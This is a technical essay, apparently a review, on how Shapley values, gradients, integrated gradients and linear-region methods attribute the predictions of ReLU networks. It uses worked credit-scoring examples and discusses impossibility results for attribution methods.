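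*DynSHAP* (2026), on explaining survival predictions that change over time, refers to an "ongoing debate" about which version is preferable. But in practice, most of the commonly used packages take the marginal view, as *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) notes, and recent releases of TreeSHAP default to it, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026).

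*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) proposes a weaker guarantee, under which a feature must score zero only if neither the model's output nor the probability density of the data depends on it. In the example with correlation 0.8, the density depends on X₂, so this guarantee would allow X₂'s score of 0.4.

### Mixed inputs that never occur

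A function can also ignore a feature for every realistic input while depending on it elsewhere. Suppose nobody can open a credit account before the age of 18, and a lender's network computes

f = 0.1 · age + 0.1 · ReLU(history − age + 18),

where history is the length of the applicant's credit history in years. No real person's history is longer than their age minus 18, so the unit is off for everyone. The length of the history makes no difference to any prediction the lender will ever make.

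The prediction to explain is 6, for a 60-year-old with 40 years of history. The reference is a 25-year-old with 5 years of history, for whom the model predicts 2.5.

| Age | History | Output | Could this person exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 2.5 | Yes |
| 60 | 5 | 6 | Yes |
| 25 | 40 | 5.8 | No |
| 60 | 40 | 6 | Yes |

Revealing the credit history first raises the output by 3.3, and revealing it second changes nothing, so its score is the average, 1.65. Age scores 1.85. Almost half of the difference between the two predictions is therefore attributed to a feature that affects no real applicant, and that attribution comes entirely from the model's output for a 25-year-old with 40 years of credit history.

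The conditional version never evaluates the model on such a person. It still generally gives the credit history a non-zero score, because a long history is evidence that a person is older. Neither version therefore guarantees a score of zero for a feature that the model ignores on realistic data but uses elsewhere. The problem disappears if the features are independent, because every mixed input can then occur.

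Training makes this worse because it does little to constrain a network's outputs on inputs unlike its training data. Frye and colleagues measured the effect with 10,000 artificial cases with 20 features each. In normal cases, every feature was a noisy copy of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the 1% that were outliers, the first five features were copies of the opposite value. They trained a tree-based outlier detector, which classified every case correctly, and counted an explanation as wrong if those five features did not get the five largest scores. Marginal explanations were wrong for about a quarter of the outliers with little noise and two-thirds with more. Conditional explanations were wrong much less often. The marginal calculation creates new outliers because it mixes cases that have different hidden values.

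This experiment shows that unrealistic inputs can change a ranking substantially. But it defines correctness by what made the case an outlier when the data were generated, and it has no separate record of which features the detector relied on. The marginal scores may still describe the detector's behaviour on the mixed inputs quite accurately.

Unrealistic inputs do not always distort the scores. Mohseni and colleagues prove that if groups of features depend on each other, mixed inputs follow a different distribution from real ones, but this alone does not make the scores wrong. In a linear model, for example, the marginal scores are aᵢ(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ]) however unrealistic the mixed inputs are. The distortion depends on how the model responds to those inputs, and users may not suspect a problem. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), a study of how people judge these methods, reports that analysts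 found one variant clearest, the one that draws every unrevealed feature independently of all the others, which makes impossible combinations even more common.

### Discarding features with a small average score

Many scientists average the absolute Shapley value of each feature over the dataset and drop the features with the lowest averages. They infer from a low score that the model does not need the feature. The zero-credit proof shows only the converse, that a feature the model ignores gets a score of zero.

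Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, show that low scores can fail completely as evidence that a feature can be discarded, even when the marginal Shapley values are exact. They consider a feature safe to discard if the other features always determine the output. Their counterexample is a function of two features whose data lie on a ring. The first feature's score is zero at every point on the ring, although the output there clearly depends on that feature. They found the function with a linear program that chose the outputs away from the ring so that the first feature's contributions cancel on the ring.

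Three data points are enough to see how this works. Suppose the only real cases are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1), all equally likely, and the model's outputs are as follows:

| | X₂ = 0 | X₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ = 0 | −1 | 5 (never occurs) |
| X₁ = 1 | 1 | −5 (never occurs) |
| X₁ = 2 | 0 (never occurs) | 0 |

At (0, 0), revealing X₁ first raises the average output from 0 to 1, because one of the three background rows has X₂ = 1, which combined with X₁ = 0 gives an output of 5. Revealing X₁ second lowers the average from 0 to −1, so the two contributions cancel and X₁ scores zero. The same happens with the signs reversed at (1, 0), and at (2, 1) both contributions are zero. The average absolute score of X₁ is therefore zero, although changing X₁ from 0 to 1 with X₂ = 0 changes the output from −1 to 1. All the credit goes to X₂, which scores −1 at (0, 0) and 1 at (1, 0) even though its value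 is 0 at both points.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues repair the method by also computing scores for the combinations that never occur. They prove that one can discard a feature if and only if it scores zero at every combination of values that the features can take separately. In the example, X₁ scores 3 at (0, 1) and −3 at (1, 1), so the test now detects it. To do this, a user shuffles each column independently before running the SHAP package, then averages the absolute scores over the shuffled rows. After shuffling, the average absolute score of X₁ is expected to be 2/3.

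They also prove a version of this result for scores that are small but not zero. If the model's outputs lie between 0 and 1 and a feature's average absolute score on the shuffled distribution is at most ε, then some function that does not use the feature approximates the model with a mean squared error below d²ε, where d is the number of features. A similar bound, with an extra term for sampling error, holds for the estimates from KernelSHAP, the method behind KernelExplainer, even if those estimates are not close to the true Shapley values.

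For a model with many inputs, the bound is loose. A constant prediction of 0.5 already has a squared error of at most 0.25, so with 30 inputs the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.0003. The error is also an average over shuffled data, in which real cases may be a small minority. The repaired test can also keep unnecessary features. Shuffling would produce many 25-year-olds with 40 years of credit history, so credit history length would get a clearly non-zero average even though the lender could drop it without changing any real prediction. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say that there are better ways to select features, and offer theirs as a correction to a method that people already use.

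Even without impossible inputs, a feature with a low average score can matter a great deal for a few people. Suppose X₆ is positive for only 2% of customers in the switch model. The average absolute score is then about 0.01 for X₃ and 0.49 for X₁. Someone who dropped X₃ because of its low average would remove one of the two features that determine the output for those 2%.

A zero in a single explanation is even weaker evidence. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) ask whether an explanation narrows down the predictions a model could make on other cases, given what the user already knows about the type of model. They prove that marginal SHAP scores do not narrow down these predictions for decision trees of unlimited depth, even if the user has any finite number of explanations. The scores do narrow them down for trees of small depth.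 So an auditor who sees a zero beside postcode for one applicant needs independent reason to think the lender's model is simple before concluding anything about how it treats the next applicant.

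## What gradients and linear-region methods recover

An auditor who has the lender's network can get the active formula directly from the gradient, without working it out from Shapley scores. In the switch model at x = (0.1, 0.2, 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, −0.5), the gradient is nonzero for X₁ and X₂ and zero for X₃ and X₄, even though X₃ and X₄ have larger Shapley values.

Gradients recover the locally active features by definition, because those are the features with a non-zero gradient component. The gradient will get a perfect score on any test that uses these features as ground truth, so that score is not independent evidence that gradients explain predictions better than Shapley values do.

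*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) fitted a linear regression to World Health Organization data on life expectancy and checked which explanation methods returned its weights. The gradient did, as did SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. KernelSHAP and four other methods returned each weight multiplied by the feature's value. The paper counts this as a failure to recover the model. But both sets of results are non-zero for the same features, unless a feature's value is zero, so the results differ in scale rather than in which features they show the model contains.

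### From slopes to amounts

Multiplying the slope by the feature's distance from its background value gives an amount of output, aᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ). For a linear model, this is the feature's marginal Shapley value. For a ReLU network, it uses only the active region's formula, so locally inactive features still score zero, but the scores may not add up to the difference between the predictions at x and r.

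A common variant, gradient times input, takes zero as the background value. It can give a feature a large score even when the output is tiny. For example, ReLU(x − 10) at x = 10.1 has an output of 0.1 and a slope of 1, so x scores 10.1, and the constant −10 cancels nearly all of it. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) criticises gradient times input for treating such constants misleadingly.

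A zero background can also hide features that a model uses. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) explains classifiers whose inputs are features extracted by a second network, a sparse autoencoder. About 87% of these inputs are zero. With a zero background, each of these zeros would score zero whatever its coefficient, so the study uses the mean of 100 training rows instead.

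### Extracting the region as well as the formula

The gradient gives the formula at one input, but not the set of inputs where that formula applies. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) introduced OpenBox, which computes both. For each training case, OpenBox computes the active formula and the linear inequalities that define the region where it applies, then removes the redundant inequalities. The remaining inequalities describe the sides of the region, and their coefficients show why an input lies in it.

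The unwrapping method of Sudjianto and colleagues produces the same formulas and adds statistics for each region, such as how many training cases it contains and how well its formula predicts cases elsewhere. Both methods list only regions that contain a training case. *Continuous Exact Explanations of Neural Networks* (Dethise and Canini) removes this limit. The user chooses part of the input space, and a solver for linear constraints finds every pattern of on and off units that can occur there. *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping* (Barua, Ahmed and Begum, 2026) describes ReLU Region Reasoning (Re3), which works on one case at a time.

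| Method | Output | Networks tried |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBox | Formula and sides of each region with a training case | Two-class classifiers with 10 or 22 hidden units, on clothing images and artificial data |
| Unwrapping | Formula of each region with a training case, plus statistics | Networks with 40 or 160 hidden units, on housing, credit and artificial data |
| Dethise and Canini | Formula and sides of every region in a chosen area | Among others, a test network with 64 hidden units and a video-streaming controller with 896 |
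| Re3 | Formula, feature contributions and distance to the nearest boundary for one case | Classifiers with 8 to 28 hidden units on five tabular datasets, plus digit and clothing images |

All four reproduce the network's outputs exactly because they only rewrite its arithmetic. Chu and colleagues contrast this with LIME, which fits a linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input. On 600 sampled images per dataset, LIME's predicted probabilities differed from the network's and sometimes fell outside the range from 0 to 1. Setting the pixels weighted most heavily by OpenBox to zero also changed the predictions more than doing the same with LIME's top-weighted pixels.

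Barua and colleagues repeated their explanations 50 times with different random seeds. The Re3 rankings never changed, while the average rank correlation between SHAP runs ranged from 0.94 on a dataset with four features to 0.51 on one with 57. But Re3 has no random step, and exact Shapley values would be just as stable. The experiment measures sampling error and does not show which ranking describes the network better.

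They also found that Re3 and SHAP ranked features similarly after averaging over many cases, with rank correlations of at least 0.75. Re3 multiplies each coefficient by the feature's value, and the continuous inputs were rescaled to mean zero, so its scores are a form of gradient times distance from the mean. Both methods would give nearly the same scores for a nearly linear network, so their agreement is less surprising than it looks.

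### How many cases share a formula

An exact formula is more useful if it applies to many inputs. Chu and colleagues trained a network to tell coats from pullovers, constraining its weights to be non-negative and mostly zero. A single linear region contained more than 98% of the training images, so one formula describes how the network classifies all of those images. Test accuracy was 86.7%, compared with 86.8% without the constraints.

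Sudjianto and colleagues found the opposite on credit data. Their network had 7,423 regions for about 7,900 training applicants, and 98.2% of the regions contained a single applicant or only applicants with the same outcome. Re3 also found almost one region per image on handwritten digits. Preprocessing the digits with a convolutional network cut the number of regions by half to two-thirds, but the formulas then describe 128 learned features instead of pixels.

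Sudjianto and colleagues consider the coefficients in such small regions unreliable as estimates of a pattern in the data, although they are still exactly what the network computes. They propose merging nearby regions with similar formulas and fitting a new linear model to each group. On the credit data, everything merged into one group, which suggests that an ordinary logistic regression would have been enough. But the new model is no longer the network's formula, so an auditor asking what the network used loses the exactness that set unwrapping apart from LIME.

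Dethise and Canini used their method to compare a network with the five-input function it had learned from. Two of the inputs determined which of four formulas applied. The network mostly gave the right features the most weight, but in several places it gave an ignored feature more weight than a relevant one. So we can't safely assume that a trained network uses the same features as the function it learned from. They also found that, over the range of conditions examined, the streaming controller jumped from 750 to 1,850 kilobits per second and never chose the available 1,200. The method took from seconds to a few minutes on their examples, but they say it does not scale to image or language models.

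Lim, Jo and colleagues (2024), in *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks*, object to the complete formula for a different reason. They think it makes the explanation confusing because it adds up units that push the output in opposite directions. In their example, the first-layer sums are x₂ − x₁ and x₁ + x₂ − 4, and the second layer subtracts the second from the first. At (1, 4) both units are on, x₂ cancels, and the network computes 5 − 2x₁. Their method keeps only the path through the first unit, which gives x₂ a weight of 1.

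On photographs, tracing separate paths distinguished the contribution of a fox's eyes from that of its ears. But at (1, 4), the path gives weight to x₂, which the network does not use there, since a small change to x₂ does not affect the output.

### Switches, flat regions and small regions

In the switch model, the gradient misses X₆, because small changes in X₆ have no effect. The region's sides supply the missing feature, but they need careful reading. In the ReLU version of the switch with M = 100, the active region has these sides, among others:

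| Side of the region | Distance from x | Formula on the other side |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ = 0 | 0.10 | X₁ + X₂ |
| X₂ = 0 | 0.20 | X₁ + X₂ |
| X₃ + 100X₆ = 0 | 0.49 | X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + 100X₆ |

Hidden units switch at X₁ = 0 and X₂ = 0, but the formula changes only when X₆ gets close to zero. An auditor who looked at the region's nearest boundary would therefore find X₁ instead of X₆, so the description has to include the formulas in neighboring regions. OpenBox may miss them, because the strip around X₆ = 0 contains only 1% of inputs and perhaps no training case. The solver used by Dethise and Canini would find them.

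The formula and the sides together also give a sufficient set of features. If we fix every feature with a non-zero coefficient in the formula or in any side, the input cannot leave the region and the output cannot change. The set may be larger than necessary. Here it includes X₃ and X₄, which have small weights in the slanted sides, although fixing X₁, X₂ and X₆ would be enough.

Flat regions are a harder case because the gradient there is zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses the example 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though changing x from 0 to 2 changes the output from 0 to 1. The paper proposes a sensitivity axiom that rules this out by requiring a non-zero score for a feature whenever the input and the background differ only in that feature and have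 different outputs.

The gradient correctly lists no locally active features, but it does not explain how the output reached 1. The region's only boundary, x = 1, adds that x is past the point where the output stops rising. For the two-unit network at (−3, 1), where both units are off, the boundaries are x₁ + x₂ = 0 and x₁ − 2x₂ + 1 = 0. They show, for instance, that the output starts to respond once x₁ has risen by 2.

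*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) introduced DeepLIFT partly to deal with zero gradients. DeepLIFT compares each unit's output with its output at a reference input, so a difference from the reference can contribute to the scores even where the gradient is zero. Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function. Gradients are the same for both networks because they depend only on the function.

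If a linear region is small, its formula may not hold at the next possible input. At (2, 1), the two-unit network computes 3x₁ + 1, so x₂ has no local effect. Suppose x₂ is the applicant's number of children. With one more child, the output rises from 7 to 8 because the second unit turns off at x₂ = 1.5. The auditor can tell from the region's boundaries that the formula stops applying before x₂ = 2, but has to run the network again or look up the neighbouring region's formula to find the new output.

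Barua and colleagues tried to measure how far an input can change before its linear formula stops applying, using networks that classify iris flowers from four rescaled measurements. With three hidden layers, they report that only 6.7% of the test flowers were certain to stay in their original regions after a change of size 0.5. With one hidden layer, the figure was 26.7%. Their calculation divides each unit's weighted sum by the length of its weight vector. This gives a distance in the input space only for the first hidden layer, since later units take their inputs from other units. The figure for one layer is sound, but the deeper networks need a corrected calculation that uses each unit's coefficients for the original features.

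Even if an auditor knows a region's exact boundaries, they can't learn from its formula how the network treats applicants outside it, unless they can assume that the network is simple or robust. Günther and colleagues found the same for common local explanations.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, use the background as well as the gradient. The method moves from the background r to the input x in a straight line, changing all features at once:

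IGᵢ = (xᵢ − rᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ( r + α(x − r) ) dα.

Each score is the feature's distance from the background multiplied by its average coefficient along the line. Shapley values have the same form, but they average over moves that change one feature at a time. Sarpong and Commey therefore describe path methods as the continuous counterpart of Shapley values.

For the earlier function f = x₁ + ReLU(x₂ + x₃ − 1), we now use the input (0.5, 0.6, 0.2) and background (0, 1, 1). Along the line from background to input, the sum inside the ReLU is 1 − 1.2α, so the unit is on for the first five-sixths of the line. The average coefficient of x₂ and x₃ is therefore 5/6, and their scores are −0.4 · 5/6 = −1/3 and −0.8 · 5/6 = −2/3.

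| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times distance | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | −1/3 | −2/3 | −0.5 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.7 | −0.5 |

The output is 0.5 at the input and 1 at the background, so the difference to explain is −0.5. Integrated gradients and Shapley values both account for this difference by crediting features that are inactive at the input.

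Integrated gradients and Shapley values differ in which linear regions they draw on. The background (0, 0.1, 0.5) is in the same region as the input, so the straight line between them stays in that region. Integrated gradients therefore equal the gradient times the difference between the input and the background, which gives 0.5, 0 and 0 for x₁, x₂ and x₃. The Shapley values of x₂ and x₃ are 0.05 and −0.05 because the Shapley calculation also uses points that mix features from the input and the background, and one of these points is outside the region.

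Sundararajan and colleagues compare integrated gradients with Shapley values on min(x₁, x₂), using input (1, 3) and background (0, 0). Integrated gradients give x₁ all the credit, while Shapley values split it equally between x₁ and x₂. The researchers call the preference for either result somewhat subjective. The choice is not subjective if the question is which features the model uses at (1, 3), because the function equals x₁ around that input.

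They also suspected that mixed inputs unlike any training data could distort Shapley values, and the credit-history example supports this. A straight line from the 25-year-old with 5 years of history to the 60-year-old with 40 years passes only through realistic combinations of age and history. The ReLU stays off along the whole line, so age gets the full 3.5 and history gets zero, whereas the Shapley values were 1.85 and 1.65. In other datasets, a straight line can pass through unrealistic inputs. If realistic cases lay on a ring, for example, the line between two of them would leave the ring.

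Nor do integrated gradients solve the problem of the switch model. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) describes Expected Gradients, which averages integrated gradients over many reference cases. Applied to the ReLU switch with a very large M and the uniform background, it gives these scores at x:

| Method | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ | X₄ | X₅ | X₆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
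| Expected Gradients | 0.077 | 0.155 | 0.203 | 0.180 | 0 | −0.315 |
| Shapley values | 0.075 | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.200 | 0 | −0.350 |

X₃ and X₄ again outrank X₁ and X₂. If the reference customer has positive X₆, part of the line runs through the region where the formula is X₃ + X₄, and that part is longer when the reference customer is further from the switch. The same paper lists methods that replace the straight line, for example with a path that avoids steep areas, and notes that the choice of path determines which parts of the model enter the explanation. Those methods change how much credit X₃ gets, but any path from a reference customer with positive X₆ still starts in the X₃ + X₄ region.

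Integrated gradients and the local formula agree exactly in one common setting, a ReLU network with no bias terms and a background of zero. Scaling the input to such a network by a positive number scales every unit's sum without changing its sign, so the line from zero to the input stays in one linear region and integrated gradients equal gradient times input. *Not Just a Black Box* shows that layer-wise relevance propagation also reduces to gradient times input when the activations are piecewise linear.

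Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, argue that the agreement is much broader. They consider any attribution that is linear in the model, has scores that sum to the difference in output from the background, and gives zero to features the model does not use. For a smooth model, they prove that the scores equal gradient times distance plus a remainder whose size depends on how sharply the function curves. They extend the argument to ReLU networks by smoothing the kinks.

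The example above shows why this extension is weak. There the remainder is (0, −1/3, −2/3), which is the entire attribution to x₂ and x₃. As the smoothed network approaches the real one, the curvature at each kink grows without limit, and so does the bound on the remainder. The result supports treating these methods as similar for a gently curving model, but not for a ReLU network whose background lies in another region.

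### A neighbourhood for each method

Han and colleagues offer a way to understand why all these methods disagree. They show that eight of them do the same thing, which is to fit a linear model to the network over some set of altered inputs. The methods differ in the alterations they use and in whether they match the network's outputs or its slopes. With zero as the background, the sets for six of them are:

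| Method | Altered inputs |
|---|---|
| Gradient | x plus vanishingly small noise |
| SmoothGrad | x plus noise of a chosen size |
| Gradient times input | x scaled by a factor just below 1 |
| Integrated gradients | x scaled by any factor from 0 to 1 |
| LIME, KernelSHAP | x with some features set to zero, weighted differently by each method |

On this account, the score of 0.225 for X₃ approximates the switch model's response well across mixed inputs, and the coefficient of zero does so close to x. Each would describe the other set of inputs poorly. Han and colleagues prove a general version, which they call a no free lunch theorem. If a linear explanation fits a model well in one neighbourhood, there is always another neighbourhood where its worst error is at least as large as that of the best linear fit to the whole model. The second neighbourhood can be far away or unrealistic, so one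 explanation could still work for every change that a particular applicant could make.

The size of the neighbourhood matters as much as its type. Suppose we apply SmoothGrad to the ReLU switch at x, with noise of standard deviation 0.5. About 16% of the noisy copies have positive X₆, so X₁ and X₂ get coefficients of 0.84, and X₃ and X₄ get 0.16. X₆ gets 0.68, so SmoothGrad detects the switch that the plain gradient misses, but it also gives non-zero scores to the inactive features X₃ and X₄. The estimate for X₆ is noisy when M = 100, because it depends on the roughly one copy in a hundred that lands in the thin strip, where the slope is very large.

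Tests of explanations, like the explanations themselves, depend on which changes to the input they consider. Han and colleagues took a network with three hidden layers and altered the features that each method ranked lowest. If a method ranks features well, this should barely change the prediction. KernelSHAP, LIME and integrated gradients were among the best methods when those features were set to zero, but the gradient and SmoothGrad did best when random noise was added instead. The winner in a benchmark that reports only one of these tests therefore depends largely on which test it is.

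The choice of method should depend on which changes the explanation needs to predict. For an applicant who could pay off a little debt, a suitable explanation is the gradient together with the boundaries of the linear region, which show how far the debt can change before the formula stops applying. Han and colleagues recommend gradient-type methods for continuous features and methods that switch features on and off for binary ones. For discrete features with more than two values, they recommend none of the eight methods.

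Postcode is a feature of this last kind, and a network usually receives it as a set of yes-or-no columns, one for each area. Each column can only be 0 or 1, so its slope describes a small change that cannot happen. The slope may be zero even though changing the column from 0 to 1 would turn on a hidden unit and alter the decision. To find out whether a different postcode would have changed this applicant's decision, the auditor can rerun the network with each of the other postcodes.

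## What attributions that sum to the prediction cannot show

Shapley values and integrated gradients always sum to the difference between a prediction and the background, a property called efficiency that gradients often lack. Efficiency makes the scores depend on parts of the network that have nothing to do with the formula the network applies at that input.

In the earlier example, f = x₁ + ReLU(x₂ + x₃ − 1), the ReLU unit is off at the input (0.5, 0.6, 0.2). Doubling the unit's outgoing weight changes the network to x₁ + 2·ReLU(x₂ + x₃ − 1). In the linear region containing the input, the network still computes x₁, so its output at the input is still 0.5. But its output at the background (0, 1, 1) rises from 1 to 2, so the Shapley values must sum to −1.5 instead of −0.5. They change from 0.5, −0.3 and −0.7 to 0.5, −0.6 and −1.4.

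The same argument applies to any efficient method, whether or not it uses Shapley's formula. Efficiency requires the scores to sum to f(x) minus the average background prediction. If part of the background lies outside the active region, we can change the network only outside that region, in a way that changes the average but not f(x). The sum then changes, so at least one score must change too. The scores of an efficient method therefore can't depend only on the network's behavior in the active region.

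The consequence is worse in a flat region. The two-unit network from the beginning outputs 0 at (−3, 1), where both units are off and neither feature has any local effect. The output at the background (2, 1) is 7, so the scores must sum to −7. Every efficient method therefore has to give a nonzero score to at least one feature that has no effect near the input.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove a closely related result. They show that no attribution can both give zero to every feature that has no effect within a fixed distance of the input and sum to the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at a reference. They also show that requiring the scores to sum to f(x) itself does not remove the conflict. If a model always outputs 5, no feature has any effect, so every score should be zero, but the scores must sum to 5.

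### The loophole, and how linearity closes it

When at least one feature is locally active, efficiency alone does not require giving credit to locally inactive features. In the switch model at x, giving 0.1 to X₁ and 0.2 to X₂ accounts for the full 0.3. A general rule could split the whole difference equally among the locally active features. This rule would be efficient wherever the region is not flat, and it would never credit a locally inactive feature.

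It would also be a bad rule. For x₁ + x₂ at (3, 1) with a zero background, it gives each feature 2, although the two terms contribute 3 and 1. In the network above, x₁ is the only active feature, so the rule would give it the full −0.5, even though x₁ is above its background value and raising it raises the output.

The equal split fails because it violates linearity. Suppose we require that too, in the sense that when a model is a sum of one-feature terms, each feature gets the score it would get if its own term were the whole model. Take x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − 1) at (0.5, 0.5), with the reference (0, 2). The term in x₂ is 0 at the input and 1 at the reference, so x₂ must get a score of −1, even though it is inactive at the input. Efficiency alone would have allowed x₂ a score of 0, with x₁ getting the whole difference of −0.5. Together, efficiency and linearity therefore force nonzero scores on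 inactive features even in regions that are not flat.

### Completeness as recovery

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, proved an earlier impossibility result for piecewise linear models. Their result is easy to confuse with the argument above because they use "completeness" to mean something else.

Let the model compute wᵢ·x + bᵢ on each open connected region Uᵢ, and let S(x) be the list of scores at x. Their two properties are:

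- Weak dependence. Within each region Uᵢ, S(x) is the same for every x and depends only on wᵢ and bᵢ.
- Completeness. There is a function ψ such that ψ(S(x), x) = f(x) for every model f and every input x. In the version with a baseline x₀, one must be able to recover f(x) − f(x₀) from the two inputs and the scores at both. In either version, ψ has to make some use of the scores.

This definition of completeness requires only that the output can be calculated from the scores in some way, not necessarily by adding them. A method that is efficient against a single reference satisfies the baseline version, because addition is one such calculation. The gradient of a ReLU network without bias terms also satisfies the definition. Multiplying each slope by its feature's value and adding the products gives f(x) exactly, although the slopes themselves need not sum to f(x).

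Weak dependence is stricter than using only the active region. Gradient times distance, aᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ), uses only the active formula, but it fails weak dependence because it changes as x moves within the region. The marginal Shapley values of a purely linear model fail for the same reason. Nobody would say that those values credit the wrong features, so failing weak dependence does not by itself show that credit is misplaced.

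A counting argument proves that no attribution has both properties in general. With D features, a region's formula contains D + 1 numbers (D weights and a constant), but there are only D scores. Two different formulas must therefore share the same scores, and no ψ can return the right output for both. With one feature, for instance, 3x and 3x + 1 both have a gradient of 3. The argument requires the scores to vary continuously with the formula, because otherwise one could encode two numbers as one by interleaving their digits. In the version with a baseline, the problem comes from the constants of two regions, so it disappears when the network has no bias terms or when x and x₀ lie on the same linear piece.

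Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate the conflict with a function of two features. It equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both features are at most 1, 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1, and 0 otherwise. The function equals 3x₁ + x₂ at all the inputs below, and the reference is (0, 0). The integrated gradients come from their paper, and the Shapley values follow from the definition.

| Input | Output | Integrated gradients | Shapley values |
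|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 6 | 2.5 and 3.5 | 3 and 3 |
| (2, 2) | 8 | 4 and 4 | 4 and 4 |
| (4, 4) | 16 | 10 and 6 | 8 and 8 |

The output is three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂ at all three inputs. Integrated gradients rank x₂ first at the first input, rank the two features equally at the second, and rank x₁ first at the third. The two features have equal Shapley values everywhere in this region, because revealing either feature alone produces a mixed input where the function is 0.

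### Giving credit to the constants

The way out that Srinivas and Fleuret propose is to stop insisting that the input features take all the credit. For a ReLU network with biases bₖ, they prove that

f(x) = Σ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σ bₖ · ∂f/∂bₖ,

and they call the slopes together with the bias terms the full-gradient. In the two-unit network at (2, 1), the slopes are 3 and 0, and the one bias, 1, has a slope of 1. The sum is 3·2 + 0·1 + 1·1 = 7, which is the output, and x₂ correctly gets nothing. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, where the output has stopped rising, the input also gets nothing. The constant outside the ReLU gets 1 and the one inside gets 0.

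Full-gradients satisfy both properties because they contain enough numbers, one for each feature and one for each bias. But a rejected applicant can do little with an explanation that attributes her result to a constant in the second hidden layer. The contributions from biases are not small, either. Srinivas and Fleuret observed that in practical networks the running averages stored in normalisation layers, which act as biases, are often much larger than the explicit bias parameters.

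For image networks, "Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization" combines the bias terms into a single map over the pixels, called FullGrad. In the paper's tests, blacking out the pixels that FullGrad ranked lowest changed an image classifier's output less than blacking out those ranked lowest by gradients or integrated gradients. The paper acknowledges that the map still gives one score per pixel, so it cannot have both properties either.

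### Three models with the same score

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) treats the question of what someone can safely conclude from the scores as a hypothesis test. A user wants to know something about how the model behaves near an input, such as whether a higher income would help the applicant, or whether the model responds to a feature it should ignore. The user answers yes or no by applying some rule to the scores.

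Suppose income runs from 0 to 1, the applicant is at 0.5 and the reference is at 0. Here are three models that a small ReLU network could compute:

| Model | Formula near 0.5 | Output at 0.5 | Score for income | Effect of a small raise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | x | 0.5 | 0.5 | Helps |
| 2x − 2·ReLU(x − 0.25) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | None |
| 3x − 4·ReLU(x − 0.25) | 1 − x | 0.5 | 0.5 | Hurts |

All three output 0 at the reference, so any efficient method gives income a score of 0.5 in each. Any rule the user applies will therefore return the same answer for all three.

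The rule might also be random. Suppose it returns "a raise helps" with probability p when the score is 0.5. Its sensitivity, the chance of returning that answer when it is true, is then p for the rising model, and its specificity, the chance of not returning it when it is false, is 1 − p for the falling model. Bilodeau and colleagues define each rate as the worst case over all the models that fit the corresponding hypothesis, so the two can never sum to more than 1. A user who ignored the scores and gave the same answer with probability p would do equally well, which is what "no better than random guessing" means.

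The theorem covers every method that is both complete, in the sense of efficiency, and linear. With several features, linearity lets us treat one term of a sum at a time, and each term can then have its own hidden bend. The construction needs two assumptions:

- The class of possible models is rich enough that a model's behaviour near the input leaves its behaviour elsewhere open.
- Some of the background lies outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.

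ReLU networks meet the richness assumption because each extra bend takes only one more unit, and a sum of one-feature functions with bends is itself a ReLU network. A purely linear model does not meet it, since a score of 0.5 over a distance of 0.5 can then only mean a slope of 1. The background assumption holds for almost any dataset, unless the question is about a neighbourhood as wide as the data.

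For SHAP, the proof applies only to the marginal version. The conditional version is not linear in the required way, because it can attribute part of one feature's term to a correlated feature.

The theorem does not apply to the gradient, because the gradient's values need not sum to the prediction. The gradient distinguishes the three models, with slopes of 1, 0 and −1. But when the region is small, it does not show the effect of a larger increase.

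Some later work checks methods against the theorem's conditions. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) introduces a method that learns scores for the internal parts of a language model, and proves in an appendix that the method is neither complete nor linear. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change anything the method computes, so the sum of the scores is arbitrary. When the method is run on a single variable, the score stays at its starting value of zero, so if the method were linear, every score would be zero. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the method, but this alone is not a reason to believe its scores.

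### Asking the model directly

The theorem concerns how a model behaves near an input. Scores that cannot show whether a small increase in a feature would help may still be good at explaining why a prediction differs from the average, which is the contrastive defence of them.

For questions about local behaviour, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a simple alternative. The user decides exactly what to ask, then runs the model on altered inputs and checks the outputs. Running each of the three income models once more, at 0.55, returns 0.55, 0.5 and 0.45, which answers the question for that raise.

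Computing the scores can take far more runs. KernelExplainer runs the model once per background row for every set of features it samples. For a model with 30 features and 100 background rows, its default settings require about 210,000 runs.

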